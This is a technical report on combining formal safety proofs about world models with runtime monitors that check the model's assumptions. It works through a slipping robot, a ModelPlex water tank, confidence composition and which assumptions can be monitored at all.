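# Combining safety proofs about a world model with runtime monitors of that model

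## What a safety proof relative to a world model promises

A safety proof for an autonomous system shows mathematically that the system will never cause a specified harm, or will cause it with no more than a stated probability. Such proofs are produced in formal verification, a field between computer science and control engineering. Unlike a road test, which covers only the miles driven, a proof covers every possible run of the system. It can do so because it is about a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, but its guarantee then depends on that description being accurate. If the road is more slippery than the description allows, the car may leave the road even though the proof is mathematically correct.

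One remedy is to keep checking the world model while the machine is running. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain that nobody can settle an assumption about the environment before knowing which environment it will be. They therefore supplement the proof with a program that monitors the environment during operation. Engineers can add a fallback, which is a safe way to stop or retreat when the monitor raises an alarm. They would like to conclude from the proof, monitor and fallback together that the real machine is safe, whether or not the world model was right. How much of that conclusion follows depends on what each part guarantees, starting with the proof.

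### The parts

A robot on a line of thirteen cells, numbered 0 to 12, is enough to define the terms. The robot starts at cell 6, with a goal ahead at cell 12 and a drop behind at cell 0. At every step it tries to move one cell forward, and either succeeds or slips one cell back. The example adapts a windy line from *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026), where the line ends in walls. This report adds the goal, the drop and all the calculations about falling.

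The robot's *state* is its situation at a given step, which here is just the number of its cell, and its *action* is what it tries to do. A *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a general definition, in which a policy may use the whole history of states and actions so far and may choose at random. The robot's policy is very simple. It always tries to move forward.

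A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. A standard form is the Markov decision process, which lists the states and actions and gives the probability of every possible next state for each pair of a state and an action. The only probability that matters for the robot is that of a successful forward move, which is 0.75 in the model. Once the policy is fixed, the probability of any event in the model can be calculated.

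The *safety specification* defines which runs are acceptable, here those in which the robot never reaches cell 0. The *harm time*, written σ, is the first step at which a run breaks the specification, or infinity if the run never does. A *verifier* is a procedure, usually a program, that establishes how probable it is that the policy meets the specification in the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal for advanced AI systems on the same three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It explains that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. The verifier could prove that the robot always issues the command "forward", but it could not determine whether the robot then falls, because that depends on what the command causes in the world.

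An *assumption monitor* is a program that watches the system after deployment and raises an *alarm*, at a step written τ, when observations conflict with what the proof assumed. A single slip doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the model allows slips too. The monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence over many steps, which recent designs do by betting against the model's predictions. False alarms can still happen by chance, so the designer sets a *false-alarm level* α, the largest allowed probability of ever raising an alarm while the model is right. Kurečka's group sets α at 5% in its experiments.

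The *fallback* is the simpler controller or safe state to which the system switches after an alarm. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, mention a backup controller, a recovery manoeuvre and a call for human help. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup system with a less demanding specification than the main system's and a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The robot might brake and stay where it is. The fallback can also fail, for example if the brakes do, and φ is an upper bound on the probability that it does not keep the system safe.

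### A bound with a condition attached

Write M for the set of environments that the world model admits. A *model-conditional proof* establishes the following:

for every environment P in M, P(σ < ∞) ≤ ε.

In words, if the environment behaves as the world model describes, the chance that harm ever occurs is at most ε. Let P* be the environment that the robot actually meets, including the real floor and weather. The robot's owner wants to know unconditionally that P*(σ < ∞) is small. The proof guarantees this if P* belongs to M, but a theorem can't establish that it does, because that depends on what the real environment is like.

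Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) write in *Alignment Monitoring* that verification results throughout the field depend on the model. A verifier computes a probability from a Markov decision process, a policy and a specification, and that probability applies to the real system only if the model matches it. They add that all models are wrong to some degree, whether an expert wrote them or a program learned them from data.

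Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) formalize the step from model to world in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which holds of a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which holds of a real system in its real surroundings. The abstract guarantee, together with an assumption that ties the model to the world, implies the operational one. They also extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published from 2014 to 2024. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, chiefly how a paper had simplified the system and where it took the simplification to be valid. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, and they suspect that accurate sensors are an unstated assumption in many analyses. A proof thus often depends on more than its stated assumptions. In the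 robot's case, the unstated assumption might be that the monitor receives the number of the cell the robot is actually in.

If the condition fails, the proof remains valid but no longer applies. A slightly wrong model sometimes gives only a slightly wrong bound, but that claim needs its own proof. Ruchkin and colleagues call the guarantees void when the condition fails, and point out that a system can hardly produce a new proof on the spot, because verification scales too poorly to run during operation. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) list common causes of failure: changes in the environment, shifts in the data and unmodelled physical conditions. Any of these can invalidate a guarantee that rests on a model fixed at design time.

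Dalrymple and colleagues sketch in a footnote how to include doubt about the model in the probability itself. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most η at each of n steps. If a policy is proved safe over those n steps, we can then be at least (1 − η)^n confident that it is safe in the real world. With η at 1% and thirty steps, that is 74%. The result has the unconditional form the owner wanted, though it weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. It also depends on η, and a ceiling on how often the model errs is itself a claim about the world, which needs someone to vouch for it just as the model did.

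### One model or a set of them

The model assigns the robot's forward move a probability of exactly 0.75. If that number was estimated from a few hundred trial moves, it is almost certainly not exactly right. As Kurečka and colleagues remark, testing such a model with a monitor is uninformative, because we already know that the monitor should raise an alarm.

A *robust model* avoids this by giving, for each situation, a set of admissible next-step distributions instead of a single one. Statisticians call this a credal set, while verification researchers usually call it an uncertainty set. For the robot, the robust model admits any success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting problem as a game in which the system picks actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the admissible probabilities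 that are worst for the system. A bound that holds against nature holds for every environment the model admits.

The strength of the bound depends on the rules for nature. Suilen and colleagues distinguish between rules about whether nature's choice in one state limits its choice in another and rules about whether its earlier choices limit its later ones. The robust models in Kurečka and colleagues impose neither limit. An environment is consistent with the model if, after every history that can occur, its next-step distribution lies in the set for that history. So the robot's forward move might succeed with probability 0.85 on its first visit to cell 4 and 0.65 on its second, and the probability might depend on everything that happened in between. An environment that leaves the band even once is inconsistent with the model. The first step at which it leaves is the *violation time*, written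 ν.

This is a real gain, because the assumption "exactly 0.75" was almost certainly false, while "always between 0.65 and 0.85" may well be true. But the proof is as conditional on this range as it was on the single number. Widening the range also raises ε, because the proof must then cover worse cases.

### How far out a correct proof can be

Let p be the probability that a forward move succeeds, and let r = (1 − p)/p, the odds of a slip. Take any path that leads from cell 6 to the drop. Turn each slip in it into a success and each success into a slip, and the result is a mirror-image path from cell 6 to the goal. The path to the drop contains six more slips than successes, and its mirror image six more successes than slips, so the path to the drop is r^6 times as probable. This is true of every such pair. The robot is therefore r^6 times as likely to fall as to arrive, and since with probability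 1 it eventually does one or the other,

chance of falling = r^6 / (1 + r^6).

This is the classic gambler's ruin problem, and lecture notes from Columbia University give the formula for other starting points and distances.

| Success probability p | Where it comes from | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | best case in the robust model | 0.003% |
| 0.75 | the single model | 0.14% |
| 0.65 | worst case in the robust model | 2.4% |
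| 0.55 | the truth, with a headwind | 23% |

The formula that gives 2.4% keeps p constant, but p may change from step to step, so using 2.4% as ε requires one more argument. With p held at 0.65, the chance of falling is lower from each cell than from the cell behind it. A higher success probability at any step can therefore only help the robot, and the worst case is p = 0.65 at every step. So the 2.4% bound covers every environment in the band, including those where p varies.

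The proof does not cover every starting cell. If the robot starts at cell 3 and p stays at 0.65, the general formula gives it about a 16% chance of falling. Li and colleagues found that many published safety guarantees also hold only for particular initial conditions.

If the robot walks into a steady headwind that nobody put in the model, the violation time is the first step. In the original example, the wind moves 0.2 of the probability towards the cell downwind, so a move against it succeeds with probability 0.55. The robot then falls in about 23 runs out of 100, roughly ten times the proved bound of 2.4%, even though the proof contains no mistake. An owner who relied on the single model's figure of 0.14% would be off by a factor of nearly 170. The wind lowers the success probability by only 0.2 at each step, but the chance of falling depends on the sixth power of r, which magnifies the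 error.

A wind from behind would also break the assumption, because it would raise the success probability to 0.95, outside the band. But it would cut the chance of falling to about one in 47 million. The system can therefore leave the model without being in danger, and the proof doesn't show which of the two winds is blowing.

A monitor might detect that the environment has left the band. But its proven false-alarm level, α, like ε, applies only while the environment stays in the band. Giacobbe and colleagues are explicit about the limits of their own design, where they prove a bound on false alarms and leave the accuracy of detection to experiments. In the headwind, neither ε nor α applies, and the robot may reach the drop before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. This leaves open what can be guaranteed when a monitor watches for the wind.

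## Checking a proof's assumptions while the system runs

Some safety proofs use models without probabilities. The model specifies what can happen next, and the proof shows that no sequence of such events leads to harm. A monitor only has to check at each step whether the model allows what just happened. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a monitor from the model, together with a proof that the monitor is correct. The method is for hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and physical quantities change continuously in between.

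### From a verified model to a formula

The running example in *ModelPlex* is a water tank that must not overflow. Its level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. At least once every T seconds, a controller reads the level and sets a flow f between −1, which drains the tank, and (m − x)/T, which would just fill it in T seconds. The level changes at the rate f until the next decision. A theorem prover, a program that builds and checks formal proofs, can prove that if the level starts in the safe range, it stays there in every run of this model.

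Monitoring the level itself would raise an alarm only when the tank is already overflowing. Mitsch and Platzer also reject monitoring the proof's invariant, a condition that every cycle of the model preserves, because once the real system has left the invariant, the proof no longer covers what the controller does next. In the tank example, the invariant is the same as the safety condition, so monitoring it would raise the alarm just as late.

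Their monitor instead compares two successive readings and checks whether the model could have got from the first to the second. The logic they use can express this directly, as the claim that *some* run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. But that claim contains a loop, a free choice of flow and a differential equation, so evaluating it during operation would be slow. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it beforehand. It replaces the loop with a single cycle and the differential equation with its solution, and it fills in the recorded flow and elapsed time where the claim only required that suitable values exist. It then discards whatever is always true. For the tank, this is what remains:

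−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T.

Here x is the earlier level, and f⁺, x⁺ and t⁺ are the flow, level and elapsed time at the later reading. Suppose m is 1, T is 2 seconds and the earlier level is 0.6. The controller may choose a flow of at most 0.2. If it chooses 0.2 and keeps it there for two seconds, the next level reading must be exactly 1.0.

A theorem links this check to the safety proof. If the system starts in a state that the proof covers, and every pair of successive readings since then has passed, the current state is safe. The argument is by induction. A passed check means that the model can get from the old state to the new one, so a chain of passed checks is a run of the model, and the safety proof covers all such runs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes the new state as inheriting the safety proof. The theorem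 requires only that the run so far fit the model, not that the model be right in general, and a program can check this fit if the readings are accurate.

The checks take little computation, since they involve only arithmetic on known numbers. In the newer of two prototypes, the controller checks for four case studies contained between 12 and 163 operations, and the faster method generated each in under 25 seconds. Checks on the whole model can be far larger. For a system that adapts a car's speed to the limit, the older prototype produced one with 19,850 operations, compared with 2,452 for the controller alone. Mitsch and Platzer left open the last step, a verified translation from formula to machine code. Rose Bohrer and colleagues later built a tool for this step, VeriPhy, which the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes.

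### Why an environment check comes after the fact

A controller check runs after the controller has chosen a command and before the actuators receive it. If the controller chooses a flow of 0.5 when the level is 0.6, the check fails and the actuators receive a fallback command instead. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, proved that this kind of recovery keeps the system inside the invariant, provided the physics follows the model.

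An environment check needs the later reading, so it can detect a violation only after the physical system has changed. Suppose a faulty valve lets in an extra 0.05 per second. From a level of 0.6, with a permitted flow of 0.2, the tank reaches 1.1 after two seconds. The check correctly fails, because the model predicted 1.0, but the tank has already overflowed. The 2018 paper has a recovery theorem for this case too, but it assumes that the fallback takes over at the start of the interval in which the violation occurs. The monitor can't trigger the fallback then, because the reading that reveals the violation arrives at the end of the interval.

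*ModelPlex* deals with this through a third kind of check, the prediction monitor. It rejects any command that could become unsafe if the real physics departs from the model by up to an assumed limit before the next decision. If the extra flow is at most 0.05, the controller in the example may choose at most 0.15, because 0.6 + 2 × (0.15 + 0.05) is exactly 1. The tank is then safe for the next two seconds as long as the limit is correct, but with an extra flow of 0.1 it would overflow again. Mitsch and Platzer state that some such limit is unavoidable, because no controller can guarantee safety if the physics can depart from the model without bound between two readings.

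A simulation with a decision every two seconds illustrated the controller and environment checks. At four seconds, the controller check blocked an unsafe inflow and the fallback drained the tank. From twelve seconds, the simulation added an extra inflow of 0.05, which the environment check caught one cycle later, at fourteen seconds. The controller check could not have caught this disturbance, which was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. Checking the environment is the main difference from Simplex, an older design that switches from an experimental controller to a trusted one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors serve the same purpose as Simplex but cover the whole model, including the physics.

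### Disturbance and noisy sensors

On a real tank, a check that requires exactly 1.0 would raise an alarm almost every time. Writing the expected imprecision into the model before proving anything avoids this. The proof then covers the imprecision and the monitor tolerates it, but the controller has to be more cautious. Mitsch and Platzer did this for the tank. In their model, the level sensor can be off by a fixed amount, the clock can run slow, and the flow can exceed the command by a fixed factor.

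When an actuator is imprecise, as when a car's wheels slip, the monitor can't measure the disturbance directly. It accepts a step if some disturbance within the agreed limit could have produced the new readings. Sensor noise is harder to handle. If each reading is within Δ of the true value, the 2018 monitor checks whether *some* pair of possible true values near the two readings fits the model. The actual values may be different, so passing this check doesn't guarantee safety. The proof therefore has to show in advance that the controller's choices are safe for *every* value within Δ of the reading.

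Checking only two successive readings at a time can also miss slow drift. In one of their examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model assumes is constant, with an error of at most Δ = 0.1. Two successive readings can then differ by up to 0.2. Readings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 therefore pass every check, although no constant speed fits them all: the first implies a speed of at most 0.6 and the last a speed of at least 0.7. Over n steps, the undetected drift can grow to 2Δ(n + 1). The monitor can detect this drift by keeping track of the range of speeds that fits all readings so far. After the third reading, only 0.6 remains. The fourth reading rules that out, so the monitor raises an alarm.

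All of this assumes that no sensor is ever off by more than Δ. The assumption is explicit, but the monitor doesn't test it. Mitsch and Platzer leave the handling of faulty sensors to separate software that compares several sensors.

### Letting a learning agent off the leash

A verified model usually permits several actions in each situation without ranking them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose among them, with an agent learning by trial and error which actions earn a reward. At each step, their algorithm first runs the environment check on the last transition. If the transition passes, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller check. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

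The second rule widens the agent's options, whereas a fallback would narrow them. Fulton and Platzer reason that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so enforcing it is no longer justified. Their safety theorem accordingly covers only environments that the model describes accurately. Safety also isn't guaranteed when the environment starts to fit the model again. The algorithm returns to the verified actions after a single good transition, but by then the car may be in a position from which even those actions lead to a crash. The theorem in *ModelPlex* requires every check since a safe start to have passed, so after a failed check something must also confirm that the proof covers the current state.

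Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated car that must follow another car without hitting it or losing it. They trained one agent with the checks and one without, then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. The results below are from an environment that matched the model, after 100,000 training steps.

| Outcome | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
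| Fell behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The theorem predicts the zero. The checked agent was also better at the task itself, but it stayed safe mostly by hanging back, and it still lost the other car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unchecked agent, but by their own counts it did so more than five times as often.

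In a second experiment, they made the model inaccurate by moving the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5% per step. The theorem no longer applied, yet after 100,000 training steps the checked agent crashed from only 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the unchecked agent. They then rewarded the agent for returning, whenever the model had failed, to situations that the model describes. Crashes fell from 41 to 34 at a perturbation level of 50%, and from 3 to 2 at 5%, but these differences are too small to show much. A follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, addresses the loss of the guarantee by verifying several candidate models of the environment instead of one.

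### Confidence instead of yes or no

A check of this kind would not help the robot on its line of cells. Six slips in a row, ending in the drop, would pass every check, and only a move the model rules out entirely, such as a jump of two cells, would fail. Detecting the headwind requires knowing how often the robot slips, which no single pair of readings can show. Other assumptions concern quantities that no sensor measures, such as the exact error in a position estimate. For these, a monitor can at best report the probability that the assumption holds.

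Ruchkin and colleagues' *confidence composition* is a method for building such monitors and combining their outputs. During verification, engineers first record the assumptions under which the proof succeeds, then break them into parts that they can monitor separately, joined by a logical formula. The formula is "A₁ and A₂" if the proof needs both a suitable starting state and accurate dynamics, and "A₁ or A₂" if it needs only one of two redundant sensors to work.

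Next, the engineers build a monitor for each assumption. The monitor uses the observations so far to compute its *confidence* that the assumption holds, a number between 0 and 1. A monitor is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often the assumption holds. For example, the assumption should hold in 80% of the moments at which the monitor reports 0.8. Uncorrected monitors are seldom calibrated, so Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, a standard method that converts each confidence to log-odds, stretches and shifts these, and converts them back. They fit the amounts of stretch and shift to data labeled with whether the assumption held. The fit can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which matters because a missed alarm is worse than a false one.

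The last step combines the confidences M₁ and M₂ into one for the whole formula. For "A₁ and A₂" the simplest rule is to multiply them, which would be exactly right if the monitors were perfectly calibrated and the assumptions independent. The group also tried a weighted average and the square of the product, which is more cautious. Two more rules, logistic regression and a Bayesian update, learn how to combine the confidences from data in which both monitors ran together. The first three rules don't need such data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

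Ruchkin and colleagues then bound the calibration error of the result. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest gaps between confidence and frequency for the two monitors. The average gap for the product is at most

max[4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂].

If both monitors are off by at most 0.05 and their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 0.14. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, which makes it nearly useless. It is this high because confidences of 1 and 0 average to 0.5 even though one of the two assumptions is certainly false.

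A separate bound limits how much the product can overstate the probability that both assumptions hold. If the product x is larger than both errors, e₁ and e₂, that probability is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). With both errors at 0.05, a reported confidence of 90% therefore guarantees only about 72%.

These results cover two assumptions at a time and require them to be independent given the combined confidence. If they aren't independent, the computed confidence can be too low, which is safe, or too high, which is dangerous, depending on the formula. Suppose two sensors each work 90% of the time and fail only in fog, which disables both. If the proof needs both sensors, assuming independence gives 81%, below the true 90%. If the sensors are redundant and the proof needs only one, assuming independence gives 99%, which overstates the true 90%.

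### Two case studies

The first case study was a simulated car whose engine is too weak to climb a slope without first gaining momentum on the opposite one. The car has to get up the slope within 110 steps. The proof assumed that the combination of starting position and sensor noise was suitable (A₁) and that the car's dynamics matched a model with the less steep of two possible hills (A₂). For A₁, the monitor simulated many possible combinations and weighted them by how well they fitted the observations. For A₂, it tested whether the last six observations were consistent with the model. The data came from 2,002 runs.

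The second was an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. A detailed simulator served as the "real" system, and the verified model only approximated its equations. A₁ concerned the vehicle's current position and heading, and A₂ concerned whether its last four observations were consistent with the model. In about a third of the 194 runs, a fin could get stuck and limit the vehicle's turns.

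The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety on data not used for fitting. The ranking score is the chance that the monitor gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and the frequency of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: error |
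|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| A₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Squared product | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian update | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination ranked the cases better than either monitor alone, but the product's average error of 11 to 13 percentage points is large if the aim is to certify a small chance of harm. In its worst range, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in both studies. Penalizing overconfidence more heavily removed the overstatement for the vehicle but raised the average error to 0.31. It barely helped for the car, because one monitor remained overconfident where it was most certain. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor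 as an early warning, not as the final check on safety.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a broader research agenda for systems that contain large neural networks. They propose that each component carry an explicit contract that lists its assumptions and the properties of its output. For perception, they suggest statistical error ranges that vary with the situation, so that later stages receive a set of possible values instead of a single one. When an assumption fails, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded, and a monitor would then hand control to a verified fallback, as in Simplex. They list combining the different kinds of evidence into one argument as an open problem.

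### From probable assumptions to probable safety

If the assumptions guarantee safety, every run in which they hold is safe, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. A combined confidence of 95% therefore partly supports the conclusion that the system is at least 95% likely to be safe. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if a monitor overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most a given amount, it overstates the probability of safety by no more than that amount.

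Monitoring works only if it covers all of the proof's assumptions. In the car study, the monitor for A₁ predicted almost perfectly whether A₁ held, with a ranking score of 0.99. It scored 0.70 at predicting safety, because the car could also fail when A₂ was violated.

The reverse inference, from "the assumptions probably fail" to "harm is likely", requires that runs outside the assumptions are rarely safe. In the two studies, 18% and 6% of such runs were safe. For the robot with the wind behind it, nearly all such runs would be safe, so an alarm that correctly detected failed assumptions would stop the robot unnecessarily.

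The word "now" is more problematic because the monitors for A₂ use the last four or six observations, while the safety claim is about the future. The mathematics connects the two by assuming that the dynamics are drawn at random once, at the start of the run, and then stay fixed, so evidence about the past is also evidence about the future. But if a fin jams a second after the check, the earlier observations may contain no sign of it.

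The proof must also cover the system's current state. The robot's 2.4% bound was for a start at cell 6, so it no longer applies once the robot has slipped back to cell 3, even if the assumption about the floor holds with certainty. The underwater study avoids this error by including the current position and heading in A₁.

Calibration also depends on the environment, because the confidences match the frequencies in the data used to fit them, and those frequencies depend on how common violations were. Suppose a third of the vehicles in the data had a stuck fin, and that at a certain reading the fin was sound in 80% of cases. The reading then doubled the odds of a sound fin from 2:1 to 4:1. In a fleet where two-thirds of the fins are stuck, the same reading raises the odds from 1:2 to 1:1, so the true probability is 50%, but the monitor still reports 80%. A false-alarm level α doesn't depend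 on how common violations are, because it concerns only what happens while the model is right. For the same reason, it doesn't give the probability that the model is right.

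## Which assumptions can be monitored at all

A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, so a low α is of little use unless the monitor also raises an alarm when the assumption is false. For some assumptions no monitor can do that, because nothing that happens in finite time would contradict them. Runtime verification, the study of how to check a single run of a system as it unfolds, has a precise theory of which assumptions these are.

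### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

The theory treats a run as infinite, but a monitor has seen only a finite beginning of it, called a *prefix*. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three possible verdicts on a property. The verdict is "false" if no continuation of the prefix satisfies the property (a *bad* prefix), "true" if every continuation does (a *good* prefix), and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, a program may be required to finish its initialization before it starts a new thread. This rule becomes permanently false if a thread starts too early and permanently true if initialization finishes first. Until then, the verdict is inconclusive. The paper also gives a procedure that turns any formula in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about the order of events, into a monitor that gives its verdict at the earliest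 possible step.

A prefix is *ugly* if no finite continuation can turn it into a good or a bad one, so further monitoring is pointless. Bauer and colleagues call a property *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, and they credit the idea to Pnueli and Zaks. They tried their procedure on 97 formulas from a survey of practical specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and would always output "inconclusive".

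For other properties, a verdict is possible at first but can become impossible as the run continues. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses a formula that one could read as "a position fix arrives at the second step, or fixes arrive infinitely often". After the first step, a verdict is still possible because a fix at the next step would make the formula true. If that fix doesn't come, the formula is true only if fixes arrive infinitely often, which no finite record can settle.

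A *safety property*, such as "the robot never reaches cell 0", is one whose every violation shows up in a bad prefix. A *co-safety property*, such as "the robot reaches cell 12 at some point", is one that some good prefix proves whenever it holds. Both kinds are monitorable. A *liveness property* has no bad prefixes, because every prefix has some continuation that satisfies it.

A monitor can raise an alarm for every violation of a proof's assumption only if the assumption is a safety property. Being monitorable is not enough. The assumption that a receiver will deliver at least one position fix is co-safety and therefore monitorable, but a monitor can only confirm it, never report a violation. Bauer and colleagues also give a formula that is neither safety nor co-safety but is still monitorable because it has no ugly prefixes. Applied to a drone, it requires the drone to hover or cruise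 until it gets a fix, unless it hovers for ever. A drone that cruises for ever without a fix violates the formula, but the verdict stays "inconclusive", as it does for a drone that hovers for ever without one.

### Three assumptions about a drone's surroundings

Suppose a proof about the drone assumes that the wind never exceeds 10 m/s. This is a safety property, because a single reading of 11 m/s is a bad prefix, a violation that no later reading can undo. No amount of calm weather confirms the assumption, but an assumption monitor only has to detect violations. It depends on the accuracy of the wind gauge and misses gusts between readings.

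Now suppose the proof assumes that whenever the drone loses its position fix, it eventually regains it. Even after an hour without a fix, the drone may regain it in the next second, so no prefix is bad. No prefix is good either, because the drone may later lose the fix and never regain it. Every prefix is therefore ugly, and the monitor can never reach a verdict.

A ten-second deadline makes the assumption refutable again, because eleven seconds without a fix is a bad prefix. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains this by the fact that time always advances: "eventually" is a liveness requirement, but "within a given time" has many of the characteristics of safety. The monitor therefore needs a clock that keeps running. If the clock stops when the receiver does, the monitor cannot detect the missed deadline.

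Assuming that the fix returns by a deadline is also much stronger than assuming that it eventually returns. If the outages last one second, then two, then three and so on, the fix always returns, but the outages eventually exceed any fixed deadline.

A proof that harm never happens usually loses nothing by dropping the assumption that every lost fix eventually returns, with no deadline. After a crash, the run can still continue so that every lost fix returns, so the assumption doesn't rule out the crash. If the model has the crash destroy the receiver, the assumption does rule out crashes, but only by assuming that they don't happen. Liveness assumptions like this one are mainly useful in proofs that the drone eventually reaches its destination.

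Extra knowledge about the system can also make a property monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, consider the rule that every request gets an answer, which has the same defect as the returning fix. If the engineers know that a receiver which has skipped one request never answers again, the monitor can give the verdict "false" after two requests with no answer in between. That knowledge is itself an assumption, and an answer to the second request would refute it. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a fourth verdict for observations that contradict the assumption.

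Adding an assumption can also make a property impossible to monitor. In an example from Henzinger and Saraç, a property requires that some event never occurs and that the system eventually stays in one mode forever. Without further assumptions, a single occurrence of the event refutes the property. If we assume that the event never occurs, only the second requirement is left, and no finite prefix of a run can confirm or refute it.

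### When the assumption is a probability

The assumption "a slip has probability 0.25" has no bad prefixes. The robot could slip twenty times in a row even if the assumption is true, although the chance of that is about one in a trillion. Any verdict on a probability could therefore be wrong, so the definition of a monitorable assumption has to allow for some chance of error.

An assumption is testable against a given set of alternatives if some alarm rule keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below a chosen level α and, under each alternative, eventually raises an alarm with probability 1. Statisticians call such a rule a *test of power one*. The definition sets no limit on how long the alarm can take.

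*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) proves exactly when such a rule exists for independent observations that all follow the same distribution. It exists if and only if there is a finite or countably infinite list of events, each depending on a fixed number of observations, such that every alternative makes at least one of them more probable than any admitted distribution does. The condition is necessary because any working alarm rule provides such a list, namely the events "alarm within n steps" for every n. Each of these events has probability at most α while the assumption holds, but under an alternative their probability approaches 1 as n grows, so it exceeds α for some n. To prove that the condition is also sufficient, Ramdas builds an alarm rule from bets on the listed events.

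For the robot, a list of two events is enough. The robust model allows a slip at most 35% of the time and a success at most 85% of the time. The headwind makes slips too frequent, and the wind from behind makes successes too frequent. Any constant success probability outside the band does one or the other, so the band is testable against all of them. The exact value 0.75 is testable too, but a test of power one would eventually raise an alarm even if the true probability were 0.7501.

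Some probabilistic assumptions cannot be tested. Suppose the model assumes only that slips have *some* probability above zero, but the robot never slips on the real floor. A monitor could raise an alarm after n successes in a row. But if slips had probability q, n successes in a row would occur with probability (1 − q)^n, which approaches 1 as q approaches 0. The monitor would therefore almost always raise a false alarm in some environment that the model allows. *Power-one sequential tests for P against Pᶜ* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves the general result: if the distributions allowed by the model come arbitrarily close to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average evidence per observation that separates the two), then the probability of a correct alarm is at most α, the maximum allowed probability of a false alarm.

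A lower limit on the probability of a slip removes the difficulty. If slips have probability at least 1%, the first 299 attempts all succeed with probability less than 5%, so raising an alarm when that happens is a valid test at the 5% level.

Both theorems concern distributions that stay the same from step to step, but in the robust model of the robot the success probability can vary, and even one step outside the band is a violation. No test can reliably catch a single such step. Suppose the success probability drops to 0.55 at one step and is otherwise inside the band. A second environment has 0.65 at that step and is otherwise identical. The model allows the second environment, so the chance of an alarm there is at most α. The probability of any event differs by at most 0.1 between the two environments, so if α is 5%, the chance of an alarm in the first is at most 15%. For the same reason,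 the one bad step adds at most 10 percentage points to the chance of a fall, but that is about four times the proved bound of 2.4%.

### Verdicts on an unknown Markov chain

A lower limit on probabilities also lets a monitor draw some conclusions about the fix that always returns. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) assumes that the system is a Markov chain, which moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. The monitor reads the current state at every step. It is given a lower limit, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition, but not the probabilities themselves or the number of states.

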